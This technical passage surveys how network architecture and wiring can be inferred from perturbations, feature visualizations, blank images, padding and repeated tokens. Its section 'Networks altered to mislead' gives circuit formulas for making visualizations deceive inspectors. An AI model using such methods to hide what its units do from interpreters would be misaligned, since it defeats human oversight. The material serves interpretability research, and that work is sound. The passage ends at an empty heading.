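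Experiments have found this grid in vision transformers. *One Pixel is All I Need* (Deng and Zhou, 2024) computed how strongly each pixel affected the output of various networks, then added up the results over 1,000 photographs and, separately, over 1,000 images of random noise. The maps for vision transformers showed a clear grid in both cases, which the paper attributes to the shared matrix. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets, 2024) extended the singular-vector method to perturbations that change only 5 per cent of the pixels. For a vision transformer, the chosen pixels formed a nearly regular grid.

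The two studies disagree about where the sensitive points lie. Deng and Zhou found that pixels at the centre of a patch mattered more than those at its edges, whereas the grid found by Kuvshinova and colleagues followed the junctions between patches. Their methods also differed, since Deng and Zhou summed gradients pixel by pixel, while Kuvshinova and colleagues looked for the combined pattern of pixel changes that most disturbs an early layer. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) provides separate evidence that alignment with the patches matters. In the transformer DeiT-S, altering a square that exactly covered one patch increased the error far more than altering an equal square centred on the corner where four patches meet. All three results seem to reflect the spacing of the patch grid, but they don't agree on a rule for the pattern inside it.

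The absence of a regular pattern is harder to interpret. Kuvshinova and colleagues found that perturbations for EfficientNet looked like white noise, even though it is a convolutional network whose filters also repeat across the image. Noise is therefore not a reliable sign that a network lacks shared weights. These perturbations were less effective, with fooling rates of 15 and 37 per cent for two versions of EfficientNet, against about 95 per cent for ResNet101.

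The frequency of a perturbation is a less reliable sign of a transformer than the grid is. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2022) optimized perturbations to the phases of the waves that make up an image. The distortion was concentrated at high frequencies for ResNet50 and at low frequencies for transformers. Caro and colleagues found a similar contrast, and among the transformers the frequency fell as the patches grew from 8 to 32 pixels. In the earlier version of their study, transformers still had lower-frequency perturbations than a convolutional network trained to about the same accuracy.

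Other measurements complicate this picture. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) used heat maps from *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019). These maps show a network's errors or internal changes when one wave at a time is added to its input. A vision transformer resisted most waves better than ResNet-50 did, but so did BiT, a convolutional network. Both had trained on more images than ResNet-50, which may explain their resistance. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) found a standard vision transformer highly sensitive to high-frequency waves, but a different training procedure reduced that sensitivity.

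Training can also make one architecture resemble another. Kim and colleagues found that DeiT-S, which was trained partly to imitate a convolutional network, was vulnerable in much the same way as ResNet50, while a version trained without that imitation behaved like the other transformers. The training images can also visibly affect the perturbations. In *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), universal perturbations for image encoders trained on satellite and aerial pictures resembled such pictures.

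The patch grid, by contrast, is part of the architecture, and it remains detectable in commercial systems. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) asked models that process both images and text, including versions of GPT and Claude, to count the cells in a coloured grid. Accuracy dropped at regular intervals as the cells grew, because at those sizes every boundary between cells lined up with a boundary between patches.

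## What do feature visualizations show about connections and symmetries?

The patch grid is a property of the whole network, but feature visualization can examine smaller parts because the experimenter chooses which unit, channel or layer the image should activate. Comparing the images for many units might show how the units are related and which earlier features feed into them.

### What activation maximization computes

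The usual method is activation maximization, which Erhan, Bengio and others introduced in 2009. Nguyen and colleagues compare it to training a network, except that the weights stay fixed while the image changes. At each step, the experimenter runs the current image through the network to get the target's activation, then backpropagates to compute the gradient for updating the image. The process stops when the activation is high enough or after a set number of steps. The result may be only a local maximum, although different starting images often lead to similar results.

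How much the final image shows about the weights depends on how the pixels are limited. Before its non-linear step, a unit in the first layer computes w·x + b, where w is its filter, x the image and b a constant, so the gradient with respect to the image is always w. If the only constraint is a limit on the image's total squared size, with pixel values measured from mid-grey, the best image is the filter scaled up to that limit, which gives every weight up to a common factor. If each pixel has its own limit instead, the best image is as bright as possible where the weight is positive and as dark as possible where it is negative, so it shows only the signs of the weights. For example, the filters (3, 1, −2) and (1, 5, −1) would both produce two bright pixels and a dark one.

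For deeper units, what a visualization shows also depends on which earlier units are active. In a network whose units replace negative values with zero, the target unit's response to the image is linear as long as no earlier unit switches on or off. At a maximum under the total-size limit, the image must be a multiple of the gradient, because otherwise some small change would raise the activation without making the image larger. The visualization is therefore the target's effective filter for the on–off states it produces. A photograph may switch on different units and so pass through a different effective filter, even though the weights are the same.

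### Why the images need regularizers

Unconstrained optimization often produces high-frequency noise, so researchers add a regularizer, which is a term or operation that favours images people can interpret. With a penalty R(x) for undesirable features, they maximize a(x) − R(x) instead of the activation a(x) alone. Nguyen and colleagues list penalties on extreme pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels, as well as methods that blur the image at every step or randomly shift, rotate or rescale it before calculating the gradient.

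The edge filter −1, −1, 1, 1 from the previous section shows how much a regularizer can change a pattern's spacing. If the target is half the sum of the filter's squared responses at all positions, each wave grows in proportion to the gain already calculated for it. Now add a smoothness penalty, λ/2 times the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. For a wave that advances by an angle t from one pixel to the next, the penalty reduces the growth by λ(2 − 2 cos t), which is largest for fine ripples. Subtracting this from the gain and setting the derivative to zero gives the wavelength that grows fastest:

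| Strength of the penalty, λ | 0 | 3 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest-growing wavelength, in pixels | 5.1 | 6.0 | 8.2 |

The filter is the same in all three cases. At a penalty strength of 16 or more, no wave grows. The spacing in a published visualization depends on both the filter and the regularization penalty, so an investigator can't separate their effects from the spacing alone, but can correct for the penalty if it is known.

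The image also depends on which quantity is maximized. Nguyen and colleagues note that maximizing the output for "hartebeest" is likely to activate the output for "impala" as well, since the two antelopes look alike. The resulting image may not show anything unique to the hartebeest unit. Maximizing the unit's share of the total response across its layer avoids this, but the image then also depends on the layer's other units.

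### DeepDream

The best-known use of activation maximization is DeepDream, which grew out of the 2015 experiments by Mordvintsev and colleagues. According to Evans's *Sensory Optimization* (2019), DeepDream maximizes the sum of the squared activations of all units in a layer. It often starts from a photograph, and in one of Evans's examples, a plate of meatballs turns into a cluster of dog heads.

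For a linear layer, DeepDream is closely related to the singular-vector method of Khrulkov and Oseledets. If the layer's output is Jx, the gradient of half its squared norm is JᵀJx. Each DeepDream step adds a small multiple of this gradient to the image, so it has the same modes as the singular-vector iteration and amplifies the same ones most. In a real network, J changes with the image, which is why DeepDream can turn a picture of meatballs into dogs instead of stripes.

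DeepDream images made with ImageNet networks are full of dogs because ImageNet training requires a network to distinguish 120 dog breeds. According to Evans, training on Places, a collection of scenes, produces arches and windows instead.

Visualizations of earlier layers look more like hallucinations. Evans lists zigzags, circles, grids, honeycomb tilings, spots and webs among the forms that appear, and some of these resemble Klüver's lattices and cobwebs. But in the cortical theory a single unstable sheet produces all the form constants, whereas the classifier's webs and grids come from different channels that learned to respond to those textures. The resemblance therefore isn't evidence that the classifier has anything like V1's lateral connections.

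### Textures from strides and patches

Some patterns in gradients and optimized images come directly from the network's layout. Consider a filter three pixels wide, with weights w₀, w₁ and w₂, that moves two pixels at a time along a one-dimensional image. Neighbouring windows overlap by one pixel, so every second pixel lies in two windows and the pixels between them lie in only one. The gradient travels back along the same connections. If it equals 1 at every output, the pixels alternately receive

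w₀ + w₂ and w₁.

With equal weights of 1, the gradient is 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on. In two dimensions, the overlaps produce a fine grid with the values 4, 2, 2 and 1. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah described these checkerboard textures in 2016. A filter width divisible by the stride gives every pixel the same number of contributions, but the texture disappears only if the weights also balance, which for a filter four pixels wide means w₀ + w₂ = w₁ + w₃.

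The period of these textures is unusually reliable evidence about a network's architecture. A blank image looks the same after a shift of one pixel. If the target is also unaffected by shifts, as the total activation of a channel is, then by Curie's principle an equivariant network, which treats all pixels alike, must return a uniform gradient. A gradient that repeats only every two pixels therefore rules out all such networks. (The border can also cause unevenness, but not a regular texture across the whole image.) A convolutional network without strides or pooling cannot produce such a texture, however it is trained.

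The texture reveals little else. A period of eight pixels can come from three layers with stride 2 or one layer with stride 8. The texture depends on the three-pixel filter only through w₁ and the sum w₀ + w₂, so the difference between the outer weights remains unknown.

A vision transformer's patches don't overlap, so its grid comes from the repeated weights instead. Activation maximization follows the gradient, so the grids that Deng and Zhou found in transformers' gradients should also appear in optimized images.

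Regularizers can remove this evidence. If the experimenter shifts the image randomly before each step and shifts the gradient back afterwards, the texture falls on different pixels each time. In the example above, the values 2 and 1 average to 1.5 everywhere. Random shifts make visualizations clearer to people partly because they suppress patterns tied to fixed positions. A smooth visualization is therefore poor evidence that a network has no strides, and the unprocessed gradient of a blank image is a better test.

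### Rotated and mirrored families

Visualizations can also suggest symmetries that training has produced. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, studied InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They found that many of its units form families whose members detect transformed versions of one feature. For instance, ten units detect curves at different orientations. Rotated line detectors repeat after 180 degrees, because a line looks the same upside down, and detectors for hatched textures repeat after 90 degrees.

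Other families differ in size or hue. Small circle detectors appear in early layers and large ones in later layers. Some units detect one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, so rotating the unit by 180 degrees has the same effect as swapping its hues. In the middle layers, rotated families become less common, and left–right pairs, such as detectors for dog snouts facing left and right, become more common. This fits the training data, since a mirrored photograph of a dog is still realistic but an upside-down one is rare.

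Rotated visualizations don't by themselves establish that the units are rotated copies. Let g be a rotation of the image and T(b) the unit that should correspond to unit b after the rotation. For true copies,

activation of T(b) on gx = activation of b on x

for every image x. The best image for b, once rotated, must then be the best image for T(b), provided the regularizer treats all orientations alike. The converse doesn't hold, because two units can have matching best images and still respond differently to everything else. One therefore has to test other images. Rotating photographs that activate one curve detector makes its response fade while the next detector in the family becomes active, as the copies should.

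Olah and colleagues also examined the weights, where the symmetry takes the form

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)).

The weight between two units stays the same when both undergo the same transformation. For example, the weights of detectors that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other rotate with the detectors' preferred orientation. In another case, units that respond to different colours on their two sides feed units that respond to a coloured centre with a contrasting surround. The centre-surround units have no preferred orientation, and the weights again rotate with the input units.

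The connections between early and later curve detectors are more complex, because the units at both ends have an orientation. Each early detector excites later detectors of the same orientation at positions along its tangent and inhibits those of the opposite orientation. When the preferred orientation rotates, these positions rotate with it. Bressloff and colleagues called this combined rotation shift-twist symmetry, but here it applies to connections from one layer to the next and to a small set of orientations. Olah and colleagues chose four evenly spaced curve detectors with clean weights to illustrate the pattern, so the example doesn't show how closely typical weights follow it.

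InceptionV1's architecture imposes symmetry under shifts but not under rotations, so its families of rotated features must come from training. To see what an architecture with built-in rotations would learn, Olah and colleagues trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1. Half of its units had 16 rotated copies each, and the other half were unaffected by rotation. The network's accuracy was very poor, but it still learned curve, boundary and fur detectors like those in InceptionV1.

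The two networks have similar families despite their different architectures, so seeing such a family can't show whether the symmetry is built in. The exactness of the copies is a better guide, because an architecture that enforces rotations gives every unit its complete set of copies, while the families in InceptionV1 have missing members and units that are wired slightly differently.

A family of feature detectors can appear to have gaps if the investigator looks only at individual units, because a network can also represent a feature by a combination of units. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) searched for such combinations with sparse autoencoders, which are small additional networks that learn to describe a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a large set. It found further curve detectors that filled gaps in the known family. The connectivity may therefore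 be more symmetric than unit-by-unit visualizations suggest.

### Checking curve detectors against the weights

Curve detectors are the most thoroughly tested case of inferring wiring from visualizations. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) observed that maximizing any of ten units in one layer of InceptionV1 always produced curves, even when they rewarded the optimization for varied images. They then tested whether curves explained the units' behaviour.

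For one unit, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations. His four categories were curves of the right orientation, imperfect curves, curves of an opposing orientation, and images with no curve. The categories corresponded to different levels of activation. The unit was active in only about 11 per cent of cases and rarely responded strongly, but curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of its average output. Some of the remaining images contained faint curves that he had missed.

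Artificial drawings allowed tighter control. Simple curves with the orientation and curvature seen in the visualization raised the unit's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. Straight lines and angles had weaker effects. But barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could change the response by several standard deviations, a sensitivity that the visualizations did not show.

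In the next layer, one unit seemed to detect upward curves but also responded at two other angles. Photographs showed that it was responding to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. The visualizations also contain small, unexplained lines at right angles to the curves, like the teeth of a comb, which also appear in networks trained on Places. *Curve Detectors* considers whether the lines appear because objects such as wheels and clocks have them, because the units help to detect fur, or because they are a side effect of a convenient way to wire a curve detector. The lines would be evidence about the wiring only if the last explanation were correct, and the visualization can't distinguish between the three.

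The weights provided a more direct test. In *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the five-by-five grid of weights from an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation contains a curve of positive values, surrounded by small negative values or zeros. The later unit therefore responds to short curves arranged along a longer one. Weights from early detectors of the opposite orientation are negative along the same path. This interpretation is simplified because InceptionV1 passes these signals through an intermediate step, and the calculation leaves out one non-linearity.

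In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then set the weights of a new network by hand, following this description. Its units responded to artificial curves of various sizes and orientations in approximately the same way as the original units. This is strong evidence that the description captures how curve detection can work and, combined with InceptionV1's weights, how InceptionV1 does it. The responses alone could not have determined the weights, because two networks with different weights gave nearly the same responses.

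Visualizations help by suggesting what to look for. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes the family of texture-boundary detectors mentioned above. Few people would have expected these units, whereas researchers had already found curve detectors in animals' visual cortex.

Visualizations can leave out important parts of the wiring. One InceptionV1 unit responds to dog heads facing either way, and its visualization is a dog-like image with impossible geometry. Olah and colleagues followed the weights and found two mirrored pathways, one for each direction, that inhibit each other over three layers before they join. They point out that the network could have used a much simpler method, such as looking for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

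Feature visualizations are also a poor way to identify a network, because different architectures can learn similar features. *Zoom In* reports curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well as InceptionV1. Some units also respond to several unrelated things, like one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. An image that activates such a unit may show only one of these things.

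### Networks altered to mislead

In the curve studies, researchers could check each interpretation against the weights. An inspector who has only the visualizations may be badly misled. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this by deliberately altering networks.

Their first method adds a small circuit to InceptionV1. Suppose that F is a unit that responds to feathers and D one that responds to doughnuts. A separate classifier E gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimized image. The circuit combines them into a new unit A, which amounts to

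B = max(0, D − kE)
C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))
A = B + C,

where k is a large number. On a photograph, B is zero and A equals F, so the unit responds to feathers. On an optimized image, C is zero and A equals D, so maximizing A produces a doughnut. Optimization begins with random noise, which looks nothing like a photograph, so E can stay at 0 from the first step to the last.

Geirhos and colleagues used this circuit to swap the visualizations of all the units in the last layer, and could also make a unit's visualization show the *Mona Lisa*. The classifier was right on 99.49 per cent of new images. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

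Their second method needs no classifier. Optimized images usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so the method adds to each unit's normal output a term that stays at zero until the activation exceeds anything seen in photographs. Above that level, the new term dominates and steers the optimization towards an image the experimenter chose. The method gave all 512 units in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, nearly identical visualizations without changing the network's accuracy.

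In the first circuit, the doughnut is misleading about what unit A does with photographs, but it reflects a real path from the doughnut unit to A, which optimization found. The image doesn't show the path from the feather unit. A visualization can therefore be evidence that a connection exists without showing that the network uses it in normal operation, and a missing feature is weak evidence that a connection is absent.

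### Do visualizations and photographs use the same pathways?

Geirhos and colleagues also devised a test for the standard, unaltered networks that most researchers visualize. In each layer of InceptionV1, they compared the activity produced by a class visualization with the activity produced by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

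The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, meaning that a visualization of a cat resembled photographs of cats about as little as photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas do. Similarity increased in the last third. Some increase was inevitable because the optimization targets the class output, and Geirhos and colleagues caution that similar activity in late layers doesn't mean the signals took the same path through the network.

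This fits the earlier point about effective filters, since visualizations and photographs pass through the same weights but switch on different units. The low scores might partly reflect differences in composition, because an optimized image often repeats parts of an object across the frame and lacks an ordinary background. Even then, the image doesn't show how the network handles an ordinary photograph.

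The result matters less for questions about architecture. Inferring the stride from a blank image's gradient relies only on symmetry, which holds for every input, so it doesn't assume that blank images and photographs activate the same units. The test is much more damaging to explanations of what a unit contributes when the network classifies photographs.

### What the best and worst images leave undetermined

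Geirhos and colleagues also proved that a better optimizer would not solve the problem. In their theorem, a unit is a function f that maps pixel values between 0 and 1 to an activation between 0 and 1. The investigator knows only the general type of f, the images that give the highest and lowest activation, and those activations. From this, the investigator must predict f(x) for other images.

A guess halfway between the two extremes is never wrong by more than half the range, and according to the theorem, no method can guarantee a smaller error. For any prediction method and any function f, there is another function f′ with the same extremes whose value for some image differs from the prediction by at least half the range. This holds whether f can be any neural network or must be one that fits its training data as well as possible. The investigator also can't be sure whether an activation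 is closer to the highest or the lowest value.

A linear unit with two inputs, x and y, shows why the extremes say so little:

f(x, y) = 0.9x + 0.1y
f′(x, y) = 0.1x + 0.9y

Both units have their lowest activation, 0, when both inputs are 0, and their highest, 1, when both inputs are 1. But when x is 1 and y is 0, f gives 0.9 and f′ gives 0.1.

This example depends on limiting each pixel separately, so that the best image shows only the signs of the weights. Limiting the sum of the squared pixel values instead would give best images with pixels in the proportions 9 to 1 and 1 to 9, which would distinguish the two units. For non-linear networks, changing the limit does not solve the problem, because the function can still take almost any values away from its extremes.

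The guarantees improve only when the investigator knows a great deal in advance. An investigator who knows that f is constant, or linear with a single input, can predict its activations. If the investigator knows that activations change slowly enough from one image to another, they can also tell whether an activation is closer to its minimum or maximum.

Because the theorem is about guarantees, it covers every function of a given type, including ones that training would hardly ever produce. In practice, a visualization is more informative when fewer plausible networks share it. The theorem doesn't estimate how many do, but it does mean that anyone drawing an inference from a visualization has to justify some assumption about what trained networks are like.

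### Do visualizations help people predict responses?

If trained units are mostly well behaved, visualizations should help people predict what activates them. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on channels of InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). In their first experiment, ten participants saw images that strongly or weakly activated a channel, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The example images were either optimized images or photographs.

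Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, set a harder task and recruited 323 people online. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel, each with a square covering a different part, and chose the copy that still activated the channel more. Someone who knows what causes the activation should be able to tell which square hides it. The accuracies were as follows, with 50 per cent expected from guessing:

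| | Optimized images | Photographs | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues: choose the activating photograph | 82% | 92% | Close to 50% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues: choose the less harmful square | 68% | 66–67% | 60% |

The range in the second row also covers photographs blurred except for one patch, and a mixture of photographs and optimized images. Differences of one or two percentage points are within the margin of error. The two lead experimenters, who were familiar with the method, also did about equally well with every kind of example.

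The first experiment shows that visualizations contain information about a channel's responses to photographs, but the task was designed to be easy. The two choices came from opposite ends of the channel's activation range. Participants also answered about 3.7 seconds faster when the example images were photographs. In a second experiment, participants saw only one example image instead of nine, and no weakly activating examples. Accuracy fell to about 65 per cent with visualizations and 73 per cent with photographs.

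One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations should mainly account for behaviour on natural inputs. Choosing channels that looked especially easy to interpret made no significant difference, which suggests an answer to the possible objection that the channels were unrepresentative.

In the occlusion task, people did no better with optimized images than with photographs. This weakens a common argument for visualizations, which is that optimization isolates the feature that causes a unit to activate, whereas photographs contain features that tend to occur together, such as a dog's eye and its face. Even without any examples, people answered correctly 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because they guessed that the unit responded to the main object.

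*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared nine models in similar experiments and found that neither larger models nor larger datasets made the units easier to understand. The most recent models seemed harder to interpret than older ones.

None of these experiments tested whether people could infer connections. A participant can match a curved texture in a photograph to one in a visualization without knowing anything about the weights. A visualization that doesn't help predict responses to photographs could also still contain a grid that reveals the stride.

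### Better constraints and current practice

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that researchers should use visualizations to generate hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always alongside other methods. The curve studies largely did this already. Adding photographs is not a complete safeguard, since other work has shown that someone can also manipulate a network to change which photographs activate it most.

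A more ambitious response is to keep the optimized images closer to natural ones, so that the network processes them more normally. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method that optimizes the input of a second network, which has learned to generate realistic images. The search can then reach only images that the generator can produce. They also describe a probabilistic version, which at each step adds some random noise to the image and moves it in the direction of

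gradient of log p(target | image) + gradient of log p(image).

The first term makes the network more confident that the image belongs to the target class, and the second makes the image more probable under a model of natural images.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) criticizes earlier regularizers because people designed them by hand, which may introduce bias. It also objects to methods that guide an image generator with a text prompt, because turning an image into a prompt loses information. Its own method, EnergyDPS, aims to avoid both problems. The title refers to a "KL-minimal" principle. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and a standard result gives the distribution that departs least from natural images while reaching a chosen average activation a(x):

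q(x) ∝ p(x) e^(βa(x)).

Here p(x) is the probability of an image under the natural distribution, and β sets the strength of the activation. When β is zero, the method returns natural images. As β increases, the unit influences the result more.

Such constraints make a visualization more relevant to natural inputs, but they add information that doesn't come from the network under study. If an optimized image contains a complete dog, the model of natural images may have supplied most of it. That model will also tend to suppress stride textures and patch grids, because photographs don't contain them. The image that is most useful for predicting a unit's everyday behaviour is therefore unlikely to be the most useful for inferring the network's layout.

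Researchers in 2025 still relied on the older tools. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) uses the basic gradient procedure for single units and channels. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to sparse autoencoder features instead of individual units, adding penalties on large pixel values and abrupt changes, and random transformations at every step.

For vision transformers, some researchers prefer real images. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that even the photographs that most activated a feature were often uninformative in early layers, because the feature responded to only a few patches, sometimes just one. The paper therefore shows the patches themselves.

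## What do blank, constant and repeated inputs expose?

A blank image requires no search, unlike an optimized image, and every shift leaves it unchanged. By Curie's principle, a network that treats all positions alike must turn a blank image into feature maps that are also constant. Any variation across a map therefore shows that the network treats some positions differently.

The principle doesn't work in reverse, because some networks without full shift symmetry also respond to a blank image with constant maps. For example, a layer with stride 2 computes its output at every second point, and taking every second point of a constant map gives another constant map. The stride appears only in the gradient, as the checkerboard texture described earlier. In the forward pass of an ordinary convolutional network, the positions near the border stand out.

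### Zero padding at the border

A filter three pixels wide, centred on the first pixel of a row, needs a value from beyond the edge. Most convolutional networks use zero, a practice known as zero padding. Take a row in which every pixel is 1 and a filter whose three weights are all 1. In the middle of the row, the filter gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, but at the first pixel it gives 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Applying the same filter twice more gives:

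| Position, counting from the border | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After one layer | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| After two layers | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| After three layers | 13 | 22 | 26 | 27 | 27 |

Each layer carries the border's effect one position further in. Pooling speeds this up by lowering the resolution. In VGG16, a standard classifier with 13 convolutional layers, the last one produces a 14 × 14 grid from a 224-pixel image. Counting through the layers shows that the border can affect all but the four central positions.

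Padding also makes a blank image more informative about the weights. Suppose a filter has the weights a, b and c from left to right. On a row of ones, it gives a + b + c in the middle, b + c at the left end and a + b at the right end. If these values are 7, 6 and 3, the weights must be 1, 2 and 4. Without padding, the output would give only their sum. Similarly, in two dimensions, the values at the four corners, along the four sides and in the interior determine all nine weights of a three-by-three filter. This requires access to the first layer's output before the non-linear step, a separate blank image for each colour channel, and a black image to measure the constant that the filter adds.

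### Position information in trained networks

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether trained networks retain the border's signal. They froze the weights of VGG16 and ResNet-152, both trained to classify photographs, then trained one small convolutional layer, without padding, to estimate from the networks' maps how far across the image each point lay. They trained this layer on photographs, but their test images included black, white and noise images. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and true positions, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation.

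| Test image | Small layer applied to the pixels | With VGG16 | With ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Black | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| White | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Noise | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.97 |

An all-black or all-white image contains no information about position, so that information must come from the networks. It was also easier to recover from deeper layers. For VGG16 tested on photographs, the correlation rose from 0.10 in the first of its five blocks to 0.66 in the last, which fits a signal that spreads inwards from the border.

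Removing the padding from VGG16 reduced the correlation on photographs from 0.74 to 0.38. The remaining 0.38 must come from the content of the photographs, because a network without padding would produce constant maps from a blank image. The reduction may overstate the role of padding, since VGG16 had learned its weights with padding. But networks that Islam and colleagues trained from scratch to label every pixel in an image also did worse without padding, scoring 12.3 per cent on a standard measure of overlap instead of 23.1 per cent. The later *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) concludes that convolutional networks cannot encode position without padding.

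Padding provides the signal, but training determines how much of it the deeper layers keep. On photographs, VGG16 gave a correlation of 0.98 after training on pixel labelling and 0.74 after training on classification. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) estimates that networks devote 1 to 3 per cent of their complexity to the edge of the image.

### Lopsided padding and blind spots

Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, used a blank image, made entirely of zeros, to diagnose why a traffic-light detector would find a light in one video frame and miss it in the next, although the car had moved only slightly. The first layer's maps were constant because the zero padding around the image matched the zeros inside it. But the filters also add constants, so the next layer received non-zero values that no longer matched its padding, and its average map had a one-pixel frame.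 In deeper layers the frame thickened into lines that spread inwards.

In the detector's final scores for the blank image, a band near the top favoured "background" over "traffic light". A clearly visible traffic light inside this band scored only 7 per cent, and shifting the picture up or down restored a high score. Alsallakh and colleagues then made test images, each with one traffic light at a different location, and the detector missed the light exactly when it was in the band. The blank image thus revealed a defect that also affected real scenes, whereas the feature visualizations discussed earlier often produced different internal activity from photographs.

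Mirror padding largely removed the band. It fills the space beyond the edge with copies of nearby values, so a constant image stays constant in every layer. After retraining with this padding, the detector's average precision rose from 49.6 to 57.0 per cent at a standard overlap threshold. But the network still isn't fully shift-equivariant. With a filter of three ones, a single bright pixel in a dark row gives a response of 1 at its own position if it is in the middle of the row, but 2 if it is at the border, where the filter also covers its mirrored copy. A constant response to a blank image therefore doesn't prove that the border has no effect on other images.

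The lines also differed from side to side, which Alsallakh and colleagues traced partly to strides. Take a filter three pixels wide with a stride of 2, and add one zero at each end of the row. With four pixels, the filter covers

(0, 1st, 2nd) and (2nd, 3rd, 4th),

so it never reaches the zero on the right. With five pixels it covers

(0, 1st, 2nd), (2nd, 3rd, 4th) and (4th, 5th, 0),

and uses both zeros. Networks such as ResNet halve the resolution five times, and the padding is even at every stage only if the image width is one more than a multiple of 32. The usual width of 224 fails this condition at all five stages.

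During training, the filters in such a network overlap zeros more often at the top and left than at the bottom and right, and some become lopsided. Retraining with images 225 pixels wide greatly reduced the asymmetry and raised the accuracy of five classifiers by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. A lopsided response to a blank image can therefore depend on the training image size as well as the architecture.

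Alsallakh and colleagues suggest that uneven padding may partly explain the position information that earlier studies found. This could apply to ResNet-152 but not to VGG16, whose pooling layers have no padding and divide a 224-pixel image evenly.

### One token repeated

The closest equivalent of a blank image for a language model is one token repeated many times. In an attention layer, each token has a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers computed from the token's current state. The layer compares the query at position t with the keys at all positions up to t and converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the average of the values under these weights:

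output at t = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₜvₜ

Many models represent position only through the weights. Rotary encoding, the most common method, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, and a method called ALiBi lowers the score of distant tokens. Neither changes the values. If every token is the same, every value is the same vector v, and the output is

(α₁ + α₂ + … + αₜ)v = v,

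whatever the weights are. The other steps in a layer process each position separately with the same weights, so all positions remain identical when they enter the next layer. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, use this argument to prove that the states are equal in every layer. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) found the expected uniformity in two trained models, Qwen3-4B, which uses rotary encoding, and BLOOM, which uses ALiBi. With repeated tokens, the statistics it measured became nearly the same at every position.

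Curie's principle isn't enough to prove that a language model responds uniformly to a repeated token, because the model isn't symmetric under shifts. Its first token can attend only to itself, while its tenth can attend to ten positions. Averaging identical values gives the same result in both cases, so a uniform response doesn't show that the connections are shift-symmetric.

The argument provides a test that needs only the model's output. If position affects only the attention weights, the model must give the same next-token probabilities after one copy of a token as after fifty, apart from rounding. Any larger difference means that position enters the network in some other way. The test requires an input containing only the repeated token, which many commercial systems don't allow.

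### Start tokens and position codes

Most language models place a special start token before the text, and it has a different value, u. Suppose that the start token's weight is c times that of each copy. After t copies, the output is

(cu + tv)/(c + t).

The start token's share, c/(c + t), now depends on the number of copies, t, so later layers can in principle use it to count. But if c is 1, the share falls from 50 per cent after one copy to 9 per cent after ten and 1 per cent after a hundred. Attention weights are exponentials of the scores, so c can easily be much larger. A score advantage of 7 makes c about 1,100, and the start token then has 99 per cent of the weight after ten copies and half of it after 1,100.

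*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proves that as a token is repeated more times, the state of its last copy approaches the state the token would have if it were the entire input. In the limit, the start token and any other fixed text before the repetition have no effect on that state. The proof covers bounded position encodings that act only on queries and keys.

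Limited numerical precision can make the loss complete. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that use position only to adjust the attention scores, with an adjustment that stops changing beyond some distance. If the computer adds the weights one at a time and rounds after each addition, another copy of a repeated letter eventually doesn't change the output. When the run is long enough, the model may reproduce it correctly but then can't stop, because its output after the last letter is the same as after the one before. This result doesn't cover rotary encoding.

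If a model adds position codes to the tokens themselves, a repeated input is no longer uniform when it reaches the first layer. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), for example, adds a learned vector for each position to the token at that position, so identical tokens have different values.

### Attention sinks

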